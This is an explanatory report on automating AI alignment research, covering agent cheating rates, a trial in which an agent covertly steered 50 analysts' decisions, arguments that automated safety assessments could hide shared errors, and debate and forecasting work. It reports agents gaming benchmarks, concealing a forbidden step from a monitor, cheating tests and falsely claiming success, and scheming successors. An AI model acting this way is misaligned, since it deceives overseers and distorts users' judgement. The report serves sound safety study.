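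A separate comparison tested whether human guidance helps agents. Thirty runs started from one of the human ideas and thirty chose their own direction, and the two groups scored similarly. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although variety had helped in the spring. The later agents may not have needed it because they began with a thorough literature survey.

This result suggests that researchers have little to add once somebody has chosen the fault, assembled the benchmarks and decided what damage is acceptable. People made those choices in every run, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if they hadn't.

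Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or concealed a forbidden step from the monitor. The rate looks low compared with the spring experiment, and the stricter rules probably helped, but it includes only detected cheating.

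### Judgement calls in a trial with 50 analysts

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) points out that people usually assume an expert who hands work to an agent keeps the important decisions. This assumption is hard to test when the decisions have no right answer, because researchers can't count how often people wrongly accept bad advice. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided this problem in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by tossing a coin.

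In one experiment, 50 professionals trained in causal inference (the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what) each spent about an hour analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members and wanted to know whether to extend it to every farm or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions involved, each with two defensible answers.

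| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison | Levels of productivity, with adjustments | Changes over time in each group (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | By how much each farm produces | Every farm equally |
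| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to make the best honest case for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival. Because a coin toss decided which option the agent favoured, shared good sense cannot explain this agreement. If the analysts had all preferred crop yield per hectare and ignored the agent, for example, they would have chosen it just as often whichever way the coin fell.

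Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the coin tosses for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the result makes sense because the choice of measure and comparison largely determines how beneficial the service appears.

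The analysts' own accounts showed little of this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper. Kahneman's confidence in his army assessments was similarly no guide to whether he was right.

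### How far the trial generalises

The main limitation is that this agent was told to take a side, and an ordinary agent might push less. But ordinary agents are not neutral, since KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preference picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The researchers also used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and an agricultural economist might well have firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had begun.

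IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that more experienced analysts were not reliably less influenced, though a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate effect of experience. Expertise did seem to help in a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 professionals used an agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often slowed down to examine the output. An invalid solution contains an error that an expert can find, whereas neither option in the farming decisions was an error.

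For the same reason, the deference may not have done any harm. An analyst who lets an agent choose between two defensible methods may be saving time for something else. The agent also seems to have improved the parts of the analysis that somebody could check. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious faults, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. This improvement was not one of the four effects the researchers had registered, but a benefit that large would be a good reason to keep using the agent.

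The harm is easier to see when many people use the same agent. If two analysts each independently follow its preference 86% of the time, they will make the same choice on 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%, of two-way decisions, compared with 50% if each had tossed a coin. A manager who asked for a second opinion might be reassured that the two experts agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus, and IT之家 reports their concern that it could make AI safety reviews less independent.

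An agent might also favour an option that is worse. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested this with 233 people making everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that advisers secretly told to promote inferior options raised the odds of people preferring one by roughly five to eight times, yet more than three-quarters of participants called those advisers helpful. The participants were not experts working in their own field, and the advisers were deliberately dishonest, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professional work.

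In the analysts' trial, the agent influenced decisions mostly because it argued for one option and nobody argued for the other. It stated its preference first on 77% of decisions, and the researchers suspect that the analyst often hadn't formed a view by then. On 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The researchers suggest that agents should present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's opinion before giving their own.

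Asking first would probably help people who would otherwise have had no opinion, but it may not be enough, because analysts often abandoned positions they had already taken, though some may have had good reasons. An organisation could learn more by having people record their choice and their reasons before the agent offers advice, then record what changed their minds. In alignment research, the choice of benchmarks would be a good place to start, because every score the agents then pursue depends on it.

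## The argument that automated alignment research would hide its errors

Choosing benchmarks is one of many judgement calls behind a company's claim that its new AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that as AI agents take over more of these calls, they could produce safety research that looks convincing but is badly wrong. This could happen even if no agent were trying to deceive anyone. The argument has five steps:

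1. Alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success.
2. On some of these tasks, human judgement is wrong in systematic ways.
3. If developers train agents to satisfy that judgement, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers miss.
4. Agents built from the same model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so their results support one another less than they seem to.
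5. A company can therefore be confident that its next system is safe, and be wrong.

The argument is against a plan in which each generation of agents helps to check the next. Researchers first confirm that the present agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of their own. The agents then help to study their successor and produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next generation, so one bad assessment can make all the later ones unreliable.

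The plan could also fail because scheming agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the successor. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. If nobody found a solution, the company would at least know that it had failed.

### The judgements in a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues name three important tasks that people are bad at supervising. The first is judging how far proxy evidence applies to a more capable system. Such evidence includes honesty tests, small models deliberately made misaligned, and signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The second is combining many uncertain results into one estimate. The third is steering a body of research, which means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough.

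Tasks that look clear-cut also contain smaller judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic scenario, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and how to present the findings. Most of these decisions probably don't matter much individually, and in the early stages of automation, people can review the important results because they set the targets and write the safety assessment. Later, agents may invent the metrics and assemble the assessment themselves, while people act more like a funding body reading the results of a grant. A flaw in a metric that an agent designed would then affect all the research that optimised for it.

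The evidence that human judgement is systematically flawed comes mainly from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. So a whole field can share a mistake for decades, but it can recover if someone can test the idea and the mistake does little harm in the meantime. Mistakes in alignment research may do more harm, because a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

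The argument assumes that most reviewers share some errors. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it well for alignment research. Studies of expert disagreement mostly find inconsistency, which averaging can reduce. Shared errors are hard to detect without a right answer to compare with.

The closest test of research steering has the same limitation. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers scored AI-written proposals for experiments. They discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores, and the final test kept only preferences they held with strong confidence. Even so, human researchers agreed with an estimated 77% of the test's answers, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%. The test has only 92 pairs of proposals, so the margin of error on the model's 60% is about 10 points, and the model may have done little better than chance. The test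 shows that models don't yet share these researchers' preferences, but not whether those preferences are right.

### Which mistakes get past reviewers

Suppose agents produce 100 flawed pieces of research. Half have an obvious flaw that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and half have a subtle flaw that they catch 20% of the time. Reviewers miss 5 of the obvious flaws and 40 of the subtle ones, so 45 flawed pieces survive. A second round of similar reviewers would catch only 12 or 13 of those 45, because the first round already removed most of the obvious flaws.

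Training can increase the share of flaws that are subtle. If a developer rewards agents for research that passes review, the agents usually lose the reward for obvious flaws but not for subtle ones, so they learn to avoid obvious flaws first. If 90 of the next 100 flawed pieces had subtle flaws, 73 would pass review.

But training might reduce the total number of flaws. If the agents stopped making obvious mistakes and made no extra subtle ones, 50 pieces would be flawed and 40 of those would survive review, slightly fewer than the original 45. So the research gets worse only if subtle flaws become more common, or if reviewers become less careful once they stop seeing obvious mistakes.

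Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect reviewers to miss more errors. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents can also produce research much faster than people can read it, and reviewers who have to hurry will miss more. Eventually, some arguments about very capable systems may be too hard for people to follow.

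Models already cut corners when they can't do a task as asked. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Testers caught these cases, so they are evidence that agents tend to cut corners, but not that reviewers fail to notice.

### How sound results can add up to a wrong conclusion

The safety assessment could be wrong even if every study were sound. Suppose a company runs ten checks on a new model, and each check has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the checks fail independently, but it is still 10% if they all fail in the same situations.

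The difference carries through to the final estimate. Suppose that before any checks there was a 20% chance that the model was scheming, and that a safe model always passes. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a model which passed all ten checks is scheming anyway:

| How the checks fail | Chance that all ten miss a scheming model | Chance that a model passing all ten is scheming |
|---|---|---|
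| Independently | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 40 billion |
| Half of each check's misses come from a shared blind spot | 5% | 1 in 81 |
| Always together | 10% | 1 in 41 |

The company would see the same ten passes in every row. Ten more checks of the same kind would hardly change the last two rows, and even a partly shared blind spot makes the estimate in the first row far too confident.

Agents may share blind spots because they have the same weights and training data, human reviewers because they have the same habits, and separate studies because they rely on the same theory. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume one account of why models behave as they do. If that account is wrong, all ten fail at once. Human research has this problem too, but different groups tend to make different mistakes. Using one model everywhere removes some of that variety. Anthropic's trial with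 analysts found that a single agent could also push separate experts towards the same choice.

Engineers who assess the safety of other complex systems sometimes draw a network of which pieces of evidence depend on which. This helps only with dependencies people know about, such as two studies that use the same technique, and the dependencies can change. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time.

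A company could instead ask an agent to pick the few studies that matter most, which would be easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice. A more promising proposal is to have an agent produce a handful of new studies that summarise what a large body of research found. A second agent would see only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the summary's score. People could then check a small number of studies closely, but even a good summary would be wrong if the original research was wrong.

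### Carlsmith's and Leike's case for optimism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, because some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. He describes three broad kinds of research:

- "Number-go-up" research, which succeeds if a clear numerical measure improves. Much capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems more able, is like this.
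- Normal science, where people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new predictions that somebody can test and whether the mathematics is correct.
- Conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal proofs help much and people have to rely on thinking about it. Philosophy and speculation about the distant future are examples.

Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Companies could therefore automate that part first and use it to improve how they evaluate the conceptual part. For example, agents could run thousands of experiments on whether a new review method helps people find errors, or on how models behave when they move from tasks with known answers to tasks without them.

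One difficulty is that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. Two experiments might measure how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, with one result about ten times the other, and repeating them might give the same two numbers. The shorter time may actually be how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. That measurement looks sound until somebody suggests this explanation, which other researchers can then test.

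Alignment experiments can go wrong in the same way. A test of honesty may instead measure whether a model can tell that it is being tested, and repeating the test will not reveal the mistake. This example does not refute Carlsmith's categories, which concern how people can evaluate research once they have it. But it suggests that automating normal science safely will require some of the judgement that he hopes this automation will help produce.

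Jan Leike of Anthropic makes a more practical case in *Alignment is not solved*, written after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. He argues that people need only build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Researchers could still read and understand what the system did, because it would work at roughly human level in their own field.

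Leike also thinks that researchers can get a long way without automating research taste. They have made some areas measurable, including learning from a weaker teacher. In others, they could write a rubric and refine it until agents found it hard to game. They could also train models on examples of good taste, or let agents try many ideas and replicate the interesting results many times. Decisions based on taste take up a very small part of the time Leike's colleagues spend on alignment research, so automating the engineering alone would make them much more productive.

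These workarounds deal with some errors better than others. Replication removes lucky results, but if the same model runs every replication, it may repeat a mistaken assumption each time. The share of time spent on taste is a poor guide to its importance, since a team can choose the wrong measure in five minutes and then spend a year trying to score better on it. Leike's strongest point is that people can still read the work, so they have a chance to find shared errors and correct the agents' instructions. *Alignment is not solved* accepts that this won't last. Once models are well beyond human level, researchers would be trying to raise a score on a test they could not inspect or fully rely on.

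### Whether capabilities research is easier to score

Even if AI can help a great deal with alignment, it may help more with capabilities. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that a company can get fairly safe and direct feedback on whether AI research is making its products more profitable. The company has no comparably safe way to test alignment directly, because the test could end in catastrophe.

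A comment on Carlsmith's essay goes further, arguing that people can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue, and later perhaps by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, regardless of individual benchmarks. Alignment may always depend on a person's final judgement, which may be wrong. If a capabilities project fails, the company can also try again. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, in which case no amount of effort on automating alignment would remove the disadvantage, and the remaining option is to slow capabilities research.

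Revenue is a slow and imperfect measure, and customers can overrate a product for a while. But revenue eventually exposes many mistakes, whereas an alignment error might stay hidden until it is too late to fix.

Carlsmith finds some comfort in the fact that poor evaluation also holds back capabilities research and other sciences, which gives companies strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. But he warns that a solution good enough for biology might not be good enough for alignment, where mistakes could do much more harm, and that it might arrive after AI has already automated capabilities research. He therefore thinks restraint in developing capabilities remains extremely important.

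### Debate, decomposition and generalisation

Better reviewers would help a little. An organisation can choose and train them carefully, or have them discuss their disagreements, as the researchers did for *TASTE*. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough and discuss two larger strategies. One is scalable oversight, in which AI helps human judges. The other is to train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones.

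Debate is a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue about whether a piece of work is right and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose one system argues that a model is honest because it passed 500 tests. The other replies that 300 of the tests contain the same unusual phrase, which could have let the model recognize them as tests. The judge can look for the phrase and decide whether it matters, without reviewing all 500 tests. A person can often check an objection that an AI system raises, but can't easily check its assurance that there are none. Debate also helps with this because the opponent has a reason to find objections.

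Experiments support debate mainly where the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people who had not read a story judged debates about it between AI systems that had. They chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used AI judges and found mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Both studies used models that are now old and questions with known answers. Neither shows that debate helps people decide how relevant an experiment is to a system that doesn't exist yet.

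Decomposition breaks a hard task into parts that people can check. In 2021, OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages, then summarising those summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the whole book. The summaries were sensible, but were as good as human ones for only about 5% of books. Rubrics split up a judgement more simply. Training on them raised clinicians' ratings of the answers in one study and made answers worse in others.

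A safety assessment is harder to split up than a book. Some of its parts, such as how much a result from a deliberately misaligned small model should count, still need expert judgement. Splitting the assessment is useful if those parts are at least easier than the original question, and nobody knows how often they are. Somebody also has to recombine the parts. Most existing methods, including debate, rely on this being straightforward, which it is when each step of an argument follows logically from the last. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, so treating them as independent would repeat the mistake in the first row of the table.

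*Alignment is not solved* reports that Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and did not make much progress. Leike's best guess is that step-by-step reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has reliable labels, so methods that improve reasoning make little difference on them. If he is right, the methods might still work on other fuzzy tasks, but researchers would need reliable labels for those tasks to find out.

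With generalisation, developers don't have to score the hard task during training. A developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are easy to check, hoping it will learn enough about what makes models honest to design better tests. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests.

Most evidence that skill carries over comes from closely related tasks, such as mathematics in another language or medical cases in another specialty. AI systems have also become good at some fuzzy tasks, including writing, but developers could train on writing directly because people can judge it fairly reliably. Claude Fable 5's 60% on *TASTE* suggests that extensive practice on checkable work has not brought equally good judgement of research proposals, though we can't tell from the score how much the practice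 helped.

To test whether any of these methods works, researchers need tasks that are hard for the judge but have a known answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts judge work that specialists can already check, or having agents continue real research projects that finished after the agents' training data ended. Another team could hide errors in a collection of papers and record which errors each review method missed. That experiment would test the main claim most directly, because it would show whether the surviving errors are of the same kind and whether different reviewers miss the same ones.

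### What slower judgement would do to timing

If AI judgement improves more slowly than other research skills, very capable AI could also arrive later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI would probably reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the level at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

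ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted that group's model, with help from Claude Fable 5.2, to see what a lag in judgement would change. In the adapted version, researchers try ideas in small experiments and run the best one at full scale. Two skills then affect how much they gain. "Transfer" is the share of the small-scale gain that also appears at full scale. "Validity" is how well the improved measure reflects what people really want, such as a more useful model.

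Suppose an idea raises a score by 10 points in a small experiment. If 60% of the gain appears at full scale (transfer) and half of that reflects real improvement (validity), the company has gained the equivalent of 3 points. AI can practise predicting transfer, because the full-scale run soon shows whether a prediction was right. Predicting validity is harder to practise, because a company may need to see a model in real use to learn that the score was misleading.

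| Assumed improvement in AI's judgement of validity, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace | Forecast for AI that outperforms top human experts |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations, the same as for transfer | June 2027 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | February 2029 |

Making one skill improve six times more slowly therefore delays the forecast date by 20 months. The delay is this short because the model measures improvement against the 2025 pace of research, and research speeds up as AI gets better. At the slower rate, gaining 3 standard deviations in validity would take six years at the 2025 pace of research but two years at three times that pace.

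The forecast also assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of AI progress, which ronbodkin considers reasonable over about two years unless markets crash. It assumes that human researchers divide their time between implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing agents, and that no company or government deliberately slows the work. Most importantly, the figure of 0.5 for how fast judgement improves is an assumption, and the few tests of hard-to-check work are too small to provide a measurement. The model is therefore better evidence that the timing is sensitive to judgement than that 2029 is the right date.

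People would have twenty more months to work on alignment only if capabilities research needs good judgement as much as the model assumes. If companies can instead make most of the progress towards powerful AI by improving scores, it could arrive near the earlier date with its judgement still far behind its other skills. At the model's slower rate for judgement, AI would gain only half a standard deviation in judging whether an experiment's results mattered while it gained 3 in predicting which experiments would work at full scale.
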